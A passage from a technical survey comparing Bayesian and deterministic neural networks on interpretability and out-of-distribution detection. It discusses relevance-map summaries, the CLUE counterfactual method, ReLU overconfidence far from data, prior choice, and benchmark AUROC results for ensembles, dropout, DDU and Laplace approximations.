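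*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) treats the maps as a distribution and summarises it in several ways. The simplest is the average, which is 4.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂ in this example. The paper proves that for some attribution methods, including the basic version of LRP, the average map is also the map of the averaged output, so a stochastic network can have a single map too.

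*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes two other summaries that preserve differences between the sampled networks' relevance maps. For each pixel, the intersection map shows the 5th percentile of relevance across the sampled maps, and the union map shows the 95th. A pixel with a positive value in the intersection map has positive relevance in 95% of the sampled maps.

Bykov and colleagues tested these summaries on handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, where a good classifier should rely on the digit. The table shows their results for Monte Carlo dropout, with 100 maps for each of 10,000 images. AUROC here is the chance that a pixel on the digit has higher relevance than one in the background.

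| Map | AUROC | Share of positive relevance on the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mean weights | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Intersection | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Union | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The average map is no better than the map from a deterministic network with the mean weights, so any benefit of sampling comes from the spread across samples. The intersection map puts almost no positive relevance on the background but misses much of the digit, while the union map covers more of both. The intersection map's AUROC of 0.17 is far below chance, probably because relevance varies most on the digit, which makes the low percentiles there especially low. The same variation would raise the union map's AUROC, so that score may partly reflect where relevance varies rather than where it is reliably high.

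The intersection map was less dependable with a Laplace approximation. The share of its positive relevance that fell on the digit averaged 0.78, compared with 0.85 for the fixed weights. The standard deviation with the Laplace approximation was 0.41, the same as if 78% of the maps had scored 1 and the rest 0, so about a fifth of the maps may have had no positive pixels.

Explanations for the same prediction also differ between separately trained deterministic networks. Maps from an ensemble of 100 such networks gave similar results to the dropout maps, with an AUROC of 0.16 for the intersection and 0.88 for the union. A single map is easier to read, but it doesn't show this variation. For one picture of trousers, the maps from a dropout network fell into seven clusters, each suggesting a different way of recognising trousers.

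Relevance maps can agree even when the networks rely on a spurious feature. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), which applies this approach to ocean dynamics, places more confidence in a data point's relevance if it has the same sign in every sampled network. But when Bykov and colleagues examined a classifier that recognised horses partly by a watermark on the photographs, the watermark was still highly relevant in the intersection map, which means that nearly all the sampled networks relied on it.

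Randomness can also make an explanation method work badly. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues report in *Getting a CLUE* (2020) that some versions of SHAP, a popular attribution method, gave very noisy explanations of their Bayesian networks. They suspect the cause was disagreement among the sampled weights. If they are right, the result supports the survey's claim.

### Do explanations survive small changes to the input?

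An explanation is less useful if it changes completely when the image barely changes. Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, measured stability as the share of the most relevant pixels that remain most relevant after an adversarial change. For example, the top 20% of a 784-pixel image is about 157 pixels. If 110 of them remain in the top 20%, the stability score is 0.70, while two unrelated relevance maps would score about 0.20.

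The experiments used 500 attacked test images from each dataset. The Bayesian networks had the same designs as the deterministic ones, but their maps were averages over up to 100 samples. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the Bayesian maps were considerably more stable, even when the attacks targeted the map itself. The deterministic maps often changed even when the class probabilities hardly changed. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, gave less stable maps than the Bayesian networks did. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian advantage was modest.

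The proposed reason is that training data determine how a class score changes between realistic images, but not how it changes in unrealistic directions. Suppose two sampled networks both have a sensitivity of 1 in a realistic direction, but sensitivities of 5 and −5 in an unrealistic one. The average sensitivities are 1 and 0, so the unrealistic direction no longer affects the map. Carbone and colleagues prove that this cancellation is complete for an infinitely wide, fully trained Bayesian network with unlimited data. They suggest that CIFAR-10 is too small for its complexity to approach these conditions.

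The cancellation comes from averaging, so a deep ensemble might benefit as well. The experiments compared averaged maps with maps from single networks, so they don't show whether it would. They also measured only stability, on which a method that gave the same map for every image would score perfectly. No user study appears to have tested whether people understand a classifier better with one map or a set of sampled maps.

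### Why is the network uncertain?

A single-pass method based on distances has a simple explanation for high uncertainty, which is that the input's features are far from those of every known class. Suppose the features of dogs average (2, 1), with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 and no correlation, and a cactus has the features (3, 5). If "dog" is the nearest class, the squared distance is

((3 − 2)/1)² + ((5 − 1)/0.5)² = 1 + 64 = 65

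The second feature therefore accounts for 98% of the squared distance. This breakdown is exact, but the network learned to compute the feature from the pixels, and the feature may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Gillis and Trappenberg add that closed-form single-pass methods provide only their own built-in measure unless someone samples from them, whereas a set of predictions allows many measures.

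With an ensemble, one can calculate how each input affects the disagreement. If member m predicts f_m and the average prediction is f̄, the variance V of the M predictions changes with input xᵢ at the rate

∂V/∂xᵢ = (2/M) Σ_m (f_m − f̄) ∂f_m/∂xᵢ

Suppose one member of a two-member ensemble predicts x₁ + 2x₂ and the other predicts x₁ − 2x₂. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, they predict 5 and 1, with an average of 3 and a variance of 4. The gradient of the variance is 0 with respect to x₁ and 8 with respect to x₂. The average prediction depends only on x₁, while all the uncertainty comes from x₂, so an attribution map of the prediction would not explain the uncertainty.

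Gradients like these can be misleading, because they describe only tiny changes. When Antorán and colleagues followed the gradient of the uncertainty on an ambiguous digit, the result was a noisy picture about which the network was confident. Their method, Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), instead looks for a realistic input that is similar to the original but has lower uncertainty. It uses a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses inputs into short codes z and reconstructs them with a decoder g. Starting from the code of the original input x₀, CLUE adjusts z step by step to minimise

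H(g(z)) + λ‖g(z) − x₀‖₁

where H is the network's uncertainty and the second term penalises differences from x₀. The explanation is the difference between the final reconstruction and the original.

For example, a Bayesian network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and whether they reoffended, was uncertain about an African-American woman over 45 with a felony charge and one prior conviction. CLUE made the network confident by changing the charge to a misdemeanour and removing the prior conviction. Another run kept the charge and the conviction but changed the person to a man aged 25 to 45. Both are valid explanations of the network's uncertainty, but they don't show what causes reoffending. Because one input can have several valid explanations, *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) develops ways to generate a varied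 set of them within a fixed distance of the original input.

CLUE also depends on its generative model. If the autoencoder is too simple to reproduce an unusual digit, compressing and reconstructing the digit can remove much of the uncertainty. The changes then reflect the autoencoder's limitations instead of the classifier's.

Antorán and colleagues also ran a user study. Participants saw one record for which a Bayesian network's prediction was uncertain and another for which it was certain, and had to say whether the prediction for a third would be certain. The survey had 18 questions about criminal defendants and law students, and its versions differed in how the researchers chose the certain record. Ten machine-learning graduate students took each version.

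| Source of the certain record | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% |
| Chosen by other people | 62% |
| Random | 62% |
| A step along the uncertainty gradient | 53% |

The study is good evidence that CLUE can help people anticipate a Bayesian network's uncertainty, at least for tables with a few columns. It doesn't show that Bayesian networks are easier to interpret than deterministic ones, because every participant judged a Bayesian network. Antorán and colleagues also used CLUE to explain the aleatoric uncertainty of deterministic networks. The method needs only an uncertainty score that changes smoothly with the input, so in principle it could explain DDU's feature density. No study appears to have compared how well people understand distance-based, variance-based and counterfactual explanations of the same uncertain inputs.

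### Do the scores measure what their names suggest?

Explaining a network's epistemic uncertainty score is of little use if the score measures something else. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested Bayesian, evidential and deterministic methods on ImageNet and found none that gives two scores that each respond to only one source of uncertainty. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, report that the benchmark covered nineteen methods and found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between aleatoric and epistemic scores. A rank correlation of 1 means that two scores put the images in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

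Paplhám and colleagues argue that a high correlation doesn't prove failure, because the true quantities may also be correlated. For example, a classifier may make most of its avoidable errors on ambiguous images. They define epistemic uncertainty as regret, the classifier's expected loss minus the lowest loss any classifier could achieve on the same input.

In their example, one image is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and the classifier gives each a probability of 0.5. Its expected loss is 0.69 nats, but no classifier could do better, so the regret is zero. Another image is certainly a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55. The loss is 0.60 nats, all of it regret. A system meant to avoid errors should therefore reject the first image before the second, while one meant to find what the classifier has failed to learn should reject the second image first.

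Measuring regret requires the true class probabilities, which Paplhám and colleagues estimated from repeated human labels. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. On this dataset, the true aleatoric uncertainty and regret had a rank correlation of 0.87, so we should expect strongly correlated scores.

They then used the scores of fourteen methods to rank the images by regret. The table shows seven of the methods. In the columns for finding regret, 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one.

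| Method | Mechanism | Finding regret with the epistemic score | Finding regret with the aleatoric score | Correlation of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | Closed form | 0.153 | 0.152 | 0.999 |
| SWAG | Sampling | 0.246 | 0.217 | 0.946 |
| Mean-field variational network | Sampling | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.962 |
| DDU | Closed form | 0.438 | 0.520 | 0.643 |
| Deep ensemble | Explicit members | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.772 |
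| Monte Carlo dropout | Sampling | 0.540 | 0.501 | 0.805 |
| Posterior network | Closed form | 0.576 | 0.554 | 0.980 |

The ranking doesn't follow the division between deterministic and stochastic methods. The names of the scores are also unreliable, since the aleatoric score detected regret at least slightly better than the epistemic score for thirteen of the fourteen methods, all except DDU. The evidential network has the best result, but its two scores order the images almost identically, so they are effectively the same score. The measure is based on how well each method ranks its own errors, so the network's result doesn't mean that it has low regret.

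Scores that are good at finding regret are not necessarily good at other tasks. On CIFAR-10H, the ranking of methods by regret had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ranking by near-OOD detection and 0.04 with the ranking by far-OOD detection. Chance doesn't explain these low correlations, because regret rankings from two sets of training runs had a correlation of 0.93. The ideal OOD score depends on how common an input is among unfamiliar data compared with familiar data, not on whether the classifier labels it correctly. A method may therefore be good at detecting that a cactus is unfamiliar but poor at identifying which dogs the classifier needs to learn more about.

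Paplhám and colleagues reject correlation as a test of whether the scores are distinct, but their own test also gives little reason to trust current methods. On two datasets where total error and regret clearly differ, they looked for the best weighted combination of each method's two scores. Across methods, this combination closed a median of only 4% and 9% of the gap between the method's best single score and the ideal. These results treat the annotators' answers as the true probabilities, and regret also includes errors that more data might not fix, such as those from a poorly chosen network design.

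### Does architecture matter more than randomness?

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, built a Bayesian network whose structure is easy to inspect. A functional ANOVA model writes its prediction as a sum of separate parts:

f(x) = f₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σⱼ<ₖ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, and the later terms describe how inputs act together. Each of these terms must average to zero over each of its inputs. Otherwise, one could raise the curve for a house's number of rooms by 3 and lower the curve for the local crime rate by 3 without changing any prediction, so neither curve would have a definite meaning.

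The Bayesian version samples many such models, varying which inputs each part uses, and draws every curve with a 95% credible interval that shows how firmly the data determine it. On Boston house prices, the curves show that prices rise with the number of rooms and fall sharply once the crime rate passes a threshold. In this case, randomness adds information to the explanation without making it harder to read.

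The added information did not reduce accuracy. On the Boston data, the typical error was 3.65 for the Bayesian version, 3.67 for a deterministic network with the same kind of structure, and 4.28 for a Bayesian network without it. Both networks with this structure have readable curves and the Bayesian network without it does not, so the structure, not the absence of randomness, makes the predictions readable. However, Park and colleagues did not test how well people understood the curves.

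However, the Bayesian version's flexibility can make it harder to interpret. The deterministic version is usually limited to parts that use one or two inputs, because larger parts require too much computation. The Bayesian version can search for larger parts, which raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.85 on Madelon, a dataset with 500 inputs. But the most important part it found combined four inputs, so it can't be plotted as a simple curve.

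A curve for a single pixel isn't meaningful, so Park and colleagues first trained an ordinary network to recognise five concepts in photographs of cats and dogs, then applied their model to those concepts. The model reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for a linear model, but ordinary image classifiers perform this task almost perfectly. The curves show how the concepts lead to "cat" or "dog", but not how the first network, which is deterministic, recognises the concepts.

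## Is there reason to expect either kind to notice unfamiliar inputs?

Ordinary training uses only familiar inputs, so it doesn't directly determine how uncertain a network will be about unfamiliar ones. That uncertainty depends on the network's design, the score used to measure it and, for Bayesian methods, the prior.

### Why ReLU classifiers become certain far from the data

The ReLU, max(0, z), is a very common activation function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU classifier assign one class a probability close to 1.

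The proof relies on each unit being either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the raw class scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. The switching points divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, so an input that moves away from the origin in a straight line eventually stays in one region. From then on, the gap between any two class scores changes at a constant rate. Unless that rate is zero, the gap grows without limit, and softmax gives one class a probability approaching 1.

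Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the raw scores by a constant. This doesn't solve the problem, because after dividing by 10 the network still reaches the same confidence, about ten times further from the training data.

Not all deterministic networks behave this way. In a radial basis function network, each class score is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), one for each training example xᵢ. These terms all vanish far from the data, so the class scores, and therefore the class probabilities, become equal. Even in a ReLU network, the problem comes partly from using softmax confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs. Class scores can grow without limit only if the features do too, which moves them ever further from the training features. A Mahalanobis detector would therefore flag the same remote input that softmax classifies with high confidence.

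The theorem concerns inputs multiplied by ever larger numbers. Pixel values have a fixed range, so it doesn't directly apply to photographs, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that softmax confidence has no built-in tendency to fall with distance from the training data, but it can't be used to predict the confidence for a particular cactus photograph.

### What a Gaussian last layer changes

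*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) showed that a Gaussian distribution over the weights can limit this confidence, even if it covers only the last layer. For example, in a classifier with two classes, "cat" and "dog", the gap between the two raw scores might be wd, where d is the input's distance from the origin in some direction and the weight w has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The gap then has a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of d.

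A plain network uses only the mean, so its confidence in "cat" is 1/(1 + exp(−2d)). At d = 10, this differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion. The Bayesian last layer instead uses the probit approximation, the same formula that replaces sampling in other Bayesian last layers:

1 / (1 + exp(−2d / √(1 + πd²/8)))

At d = 10, the confidence is about 0.96. As d increases further, the numerator and the square root both grow in proportion to d, so their ratio approaches a constant and the confidence never exceeds 0.961.

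Sampling the weights gives nearly the same limit. About 97.7% of the sampled weights are positive, and far from the data, networks with those weights give "cat" a probability near 1. The other 2.3% predict "dog" and give "cat" a probability near 0, so the exact average for "cat" approaches 0.977, slightly above the approximation.

Confidence can be bounded and still be high. A classifier's confidence is below 0.96 on many ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, so a threshold high enough to reject the remote input would also reject those photographs.

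The general bound for the last layer is 1/(1 + exp(−b)), with

b = ‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)

where μ is the mean of the weights and λ is their smallest variance in any direction. The example has ‖μ‖ = 2 and λ = 1, which gives 0.96. If the data reduced the standard deviation in just one direction to 0.1, b would be about 32 and the bound would be practically 1. Actual confidence could be lower, but the theorem would no longer guarantee anything useful. More training data generally reduce these variances, so the guarantee tends to weaken as the dataset grows.

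A wider prior lowers confidence far from the data, but it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs, which limits how wide it can usefully be. The proof also covers only two classes, although Kristiadi and colleagues report good experimental results with more. With the probit formula, the benefit doesn't require randomness at prediction time.

The same three researchers proposed a stronger remedy in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020). It adds a Gaussian process whose variance is negligible near the origin, where the data should lie, and grows with d³. Without this addition, the variance of the score gap in the example grows with d², which is just enough to keep the ratio constant. The table shows the effect of adding d³/10 to the variance.

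| Distance d | Plain network | Gaussian last layer | With added cubic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

Confidence now falls towards 0.5, and the proof extends to any number of classes. However, the added variance depends only on the size of the input values, so a cactus photograph with the same range of brightness as a dog photograph would receive about the same amount. Applying the extra variance to the network's internal features as well can help, but the result then depends on whether those features distinguish a cactus from a dog.

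### Exact Bayesian inference still depends on the prior

These results concern Gaussian approximations to the posterior. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that even exact inference detects unfamiliar inputs only if the prior over functions suits the task.

Their simplest example has only two possible models, g and h, which make different predictions for every input. Once the training data show that g is correct, no epistemic uncertainty remains about any input, including those far from the data. Epistemic uncertainty therefore can't be used to detect unfamiliar inputs in this example, even though the inference is perfect.

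A Gaussian process can behave very differently. Suppose its prior variance is 1 everywhere and the correlation between two inputs at distance r is exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades. After one noise-free observation, the variance at distance r from it is

1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²)

The remaining variance is 0 at the observation, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. Data reduce uncertainty only nearby, so the remaining variance is higher in regions where the training data are sparser.

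The priors of ordinary ReLU networks lack this property. D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide networks, for which Bayesian inference has an exact solution. The prior variance of a ReLU network increases with distance from the origin, so an input near the origin can have fairly low uncertainty even with no training data nearby. On a two-dimensional problem, the uncertainty followed the data much less closely than with the Gaussian process above. Networks of ordinary width, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), behaved similarly. Replacing the ReLU with a cosine made the uncertainty follow the data well. But these were small problems, and the link between variance and data density probably weakens for inputs with as many dimensions as a photograph.

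They also trained an infinitely wide ReLU network to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. Its highest uncertainty on a digit was far above its lowest uncertainty on a picture of clothing. These are extreme cases, so they show that uncertainties for the two groups overlap, but not that detection fails on average.

A prior chosen for accuracy can also be a poor one for detection. On data with a repeating pattern, a periodic prior had about half the test error of a general-purpose one (0.014 compared with 0.029). But its uncertainty also stayed low outside the range of the training data, because it extended the pattern there. That confidence is justified if the pattern does continue, but it is useless for detecting inputs outside that range.

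### Near-exact posteriors on shifted data

The large HMC experiment on CIFAR-10 gives some idea of how a nearly exact posterior performs on images. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* reports that the posterior's averaged confidence detected photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for a deep ensemble and 0.99 for a Mahalanobis detector. The posterior was less accurate on corrupted photographs than every approximate method in the comparison.

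Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explain why Bayesian neural networks can lose accuracy on corrupted images. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian network classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for a single conventionally trained network. On clean images, the Bayesian network was more accurate by over 5 percentage points.

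Handwritten digits illustrate the cause. The corner pixels are black (0) in every training image, so the weights that multiply them never affect a prediction during training. The data therefore provide no information about these weights, and their posterior is the same as their prior. If a corrupted image has bright corners, each sampled network multiplies them by random weights drawn from the prior. With 100 such pixels at a brightness of 0.5 and weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, the input to a unit gains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Conventional training penalises large weights and pushes the unused ones towards zero, so a single network largely ignores the corners. The same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training data.

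These experiments measured accuracy, but the same mechanism could help detect unfamiliar inputs. Random weights on the corner pixels make the sampled networks disagree when an image contains something there that no training image did. The change would not affect a conventionally trained network, which might remain confident. Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that keeps such weights small, which improves accuracy on corrupted images but should also remove some of this disagreement. This is another case of the conflict that D'Angelo and Henning describe.

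### Does distance in feature space track unfamiliarity?

Distance-based single-pass methods can detect an unfamiliar input only if its features are far from those of the training data. Spectral normalisation limits how much a residual network can shrink distances between inputs, but those distances may not reflect how unfamiliar an input is. Liu and colleagues define SNGP's goal using a "semantically meaningful" distance, which pixel values don't provide.

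The definition also has a technical problem because it requires uncertainty to increase with the average squared distance to the training data. Suppose half the training examples are at −10 and half at 10. The average squared distance is 100 for an input at 0, where there are no examples, and 200 for an input at 10, where half of them lie. Taken literally, the definition requires more uncertainty for the familiar input. The Gaussian process in SNGP avoids this problem because its variance depends mainly on nearby examples.

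Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested the assumption on ordinary classifiers. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require the details that separate cats from dogs, so the features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

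Spectral normalisation might not help much here. It could preserve the distance between a dog photograph and a cat photograph, but two cat photographs can differ just as much in their pixels. The detector works only if dogs lie further from cats than cats lie from one another, and limiting how much the network shrinks distances does not ensure this.

Useful features can also get lost among irrelevant ones. Using four networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues compared the usual Mahalanobis distance with a version limited to the directions that best separated familiar images from one particular unfamiliar dataset. The limited version's AUROC was more than 10 percentage points higher on average. But in one network, the best directions for detecting one dataset made detection worse on two others. Someone who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect therefore can't choose the best directions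 in advance.

### Do detection scores measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues argue more broadly that detectors built on ordinary classifiers measure the wrong quantity. Distance-based scores measure whether the features are unusual, and uncertainty-based scores measure the network's uncertainty about which known class to choose, but neither measures the probability that an input comes from a different source.

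A network can be unsure about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Some familiar ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a network should be unsure how to label them. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were also as confident about unfamiliar images of striped textures as about familiar images, and detection was no better than chance.

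The probability that an input is unfamiliar depends both on how common it is among familiar data and on what unfamiliar inputs are like, so estimating only the first doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose familiar inputs follow a Gaussian centred at 0 and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns −3 and 3 the same density, although 3 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Scoring inputs by this density gives an AUROC of 0.86, while using the input's value as the score gives 0.92. A detector trained only on familiar data cannot learn that larger values are more likely to be unfamiliar.

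This reasoning shows that detection always involves an assumption about unfamiliar inputs, but the usual assumptions can still be useful. A density score with an AUROC of 0.86 distinguishes many unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues accept that existing methods sometimes give reasonable results and that training on more varied data generally helps, but they argue that some error will remain. To estimate how much, they trained a linear classifier on the features of familiar and unfamiliar images and treated its errors as unavoidable. Even for a very large network pretrained on internet images, this error was above 5% on a difficult dataset. The estimate isn't a strict limit, because a non-linear classifier might separate some images that the linear one couldn't.

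One argument against using epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs is that it vanishes with unlimited familiar data, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In one experiment, a Bayesian last layer was fitted to fixed features of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, detection worsened until it was close to a deterministic network's. This agrees with the last-layer bound, which also weakens as the weights become more certain.

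But epistemic uncertainty doesn't have to vanish everywhere. The weights on corner pixels that are always black keep their prior distribution however many digits the network is trained on, and a Gaussian process can remain uncertain far from its training data, however much there is. The argument is strongest for models in which familiar data determine every weight, such as a Bayesian last layer whose features all vary across the training set. For other models, whether uncertainty remains on unfamiliar inputs depends on the prior.

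Some apparent failures also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark's supposedly unfamiliar images included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents its finding as complementing Li and colleagues' argument, since better test design can remove this kind of error but not the kind they describe.

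Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, accept much of the criticism and propose modelling the inputs as well as the labels. This would address cases where every member of an ensemble confidently makes the same mistake, but the two-Gaussian example shows that a model of familiar inputs can't replace knowledge of unfamiliar ones.

They also point out that the mutual information of an ensemble with M members cannot exceed ln M, so inputs with different degrees of unfamiliarity could in principle receive the same maximum score. This limit probably matters little in practice, because too little disagreement between members seems to be a much more common problem. For five members the limit is 1.61 nats, but the five separately trained networks of Fort and colleagues reached only about 0.08 nats on house numbers.

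### Why epistemic uncertainty can shrink as models grow

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes one way disagreement can disappear. Suppose half of all trained networks are certain that a cactus is a cat and the other half are certain that it is a dog. Two individual networks may contradict each other completely, but if the predictions of 100 networks are averaged in each of two groups, both groups will predict nearly (0.5, 0.5). The total entropy is still about 0.69 nats, but the mutual information between the groups is close to zero, so these measures no longer distinguish the cactus from an ambiguous input such as a blurred photograph.

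The disagreement still exists within each group. Mutual information across all the individual networks equals the disagreement between groups plus the average disagreement within them. With larger groups, more of this total comes from disagreement within groups, which the group averages don't show.

To test this, Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of increasing size, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. On photographs of house numbers, mutual information between the groups fell sharply as the groups grew, while its AUROC declined slowly. Part of the fall in mutual information came from having fewer groups, since estimates from fewer predictions are lower. Going from 24 groups to two would roughly halve the estimate even if the groups stayed the same size, while averaging twelve networks in each group would divide it by about twelve.

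Kirsch suggests that a single large network may work like such a group, because each layer averages the contributions of many units. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, wider networks had lower uncertainty, measured by mutual information, on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Their accuracy stayed about the same, but AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing improved slightly with width. Kirsch cites earlier work in which wider networks of this type became significantly worse at detection when trained on CIFAR-10, so the effect of width on detection seems to depend on the task.

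If wide networks do hide disagreement, it should be recoverable. Kirsch selected ten subsets of one wide network's weights, each of which still classified digits well. Their mutual information was nearly as high as that of ten separately trained networks, but their total entropy detected clothing less well than the original network's softmax entropy. The selection process also deliberately made the subsets different, so it might have created some of the disagreement it was meant to reveal. Kirsch considers the results consistent with the explanation but not proof of it.

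If larger networks replace the smaller ones in an ensemble, a threshold chosen for the smaller networks may accept unfamiliar inputs, even if the ranking of inputs stays the same.

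## Which kind detects out-of-distribution inputs better in experiments?

Theory doesn't settle which kind of network is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. One of the broadest experimental comparisons is the benchmark that Hofman and colleagues published in November 2026 with their software package, probly. Its results favour comparing several separately trained networks, and give little evidence that randomness at prediction time helps by itself.

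### The probly benchmark

The benchmark follows OpenOOD, a standard collection of datasets and rules for testing OOD detectors, and uses ImageNet and CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data. For ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues used ResNet-50, with SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD data and iNaturalist and textures as far-OOD data. For CIFAR-10, they used the smaller ResNet-18, with CIFAR-100 as near-OOD data and images of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD data.

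Each method ran with three random seeds and used the epistemic score from the paper that introduced it. For the deep ensemble and the methods that draw samples, this score was mutual information, the part of the total entropy that comes from disagreement between predictions. For DDU, it was feature density. The table shows average AUROC.

| Method | Mechanism | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
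|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | One fixed pass | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Plain network with temperature scaling | One fixed pass | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| DDU | Closed form | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| SNGP | Sampling, last layer only | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Sampling | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Mean-field variational network | Sampling | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
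| Laplace approximation | Sampling | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Deep ensemble | Explicit members | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| The same ensemble as a credal set | Explicit members | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

Monte Carlo dropout took 100 passes per image, but it did no better than the plain network on ImageNet and did worse on CIFAR-10. The variational network never beat the plain network either. Among the sampling methods, only the Laplace approximation matched the deep ensemble on ImageNet, but it did slightly worse than the plain network on CIFAR-10.

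The deep ensemble beat the plain network in all four columns. Its largest lead was on far-OOD ImageNet data, where it ranks about 820 of 1,000 random pairs correctly, compared with 779 for the plain network. Since every member has fixed weights, this advantage comes from separate training runs.

Separate training also seems to help stochastic networks. Hofman and colleagues trained ten variational networks with different priors and compared their average predictions. On ImageNet, this combination reached 0.800 on near-OOD and 0.823 on far-OOD images, well above the single variational network. But it also used a different uncertainty score, so the extra networks may not account for the whole improvement.

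An ensemble with several members can still detect out-of-distribution inputs poorly. One with ten output layers on one shared body had an AUROC of about 0.50 on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. On ImageNet, its near-OOD average was 0.681, with 0.803 on NINCO but only 0.559 on SSB-hard.

The ranking of methods can also change with the dataset. On CIFAR-10, dropout detected handwritten digits slightly better than the deep ensemble did (0.945 compared with 0.939), but it was much worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images (0.838 compared with 0.901).

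### Why DDU does well on CIFAR-10 and badly on ImageNet

DDU detects out-of-distribution inputs about as well as the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, using a single network and a single forward pass. On near-OOD ImageNet images, however, it scores almost 0.10 lower than the plain network.

The amount of data per class is one likely reason. ImageNet has too few images per class to determine DDU's class Gaussians over ResNet-50's features. ResNet-18 produces only 512 features, and CIFAR-10 has enough training images per class (about 4,500 after Hofman and colleagues set some aside) to estimate how those features vary together.

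Training is another possible reason. The CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch for 200 epochs, while the ImageNet networks started from pretrained weights and trained for only 20 epochs. That may have been too little time for spectral normalisation to reshape their features. Hofman and colleagues didn't test either explanation separately.

They recommend deep ensembles to users who want one method for several tasks, and DDU to those who also need efficiency. The DDU recommendation suits CIFAR-10, but the plain network is simpler and would work better for someone with 1,000 classes who expects near-OOD inputs.

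### The score matters as well as the network

The last two rows of the table use the same trained networks and differ only in how they calculate uncertainty. The last row uses a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that are all considered plausible. It includes every distribution in which each class's probability lies between the lowest and highest values that any ensemble member gives that class. The epistemic score is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest.

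Suppose an ensemble has ten members, and each gives either "cat" or "dog" a probability of 0.99. If the members split five to five, the mutual information is 0.64 nats. If they split nine to one, it is 0.29 nats. The credal score is 0.64 in both cases, because it depends on the most extreme members, however few there are.

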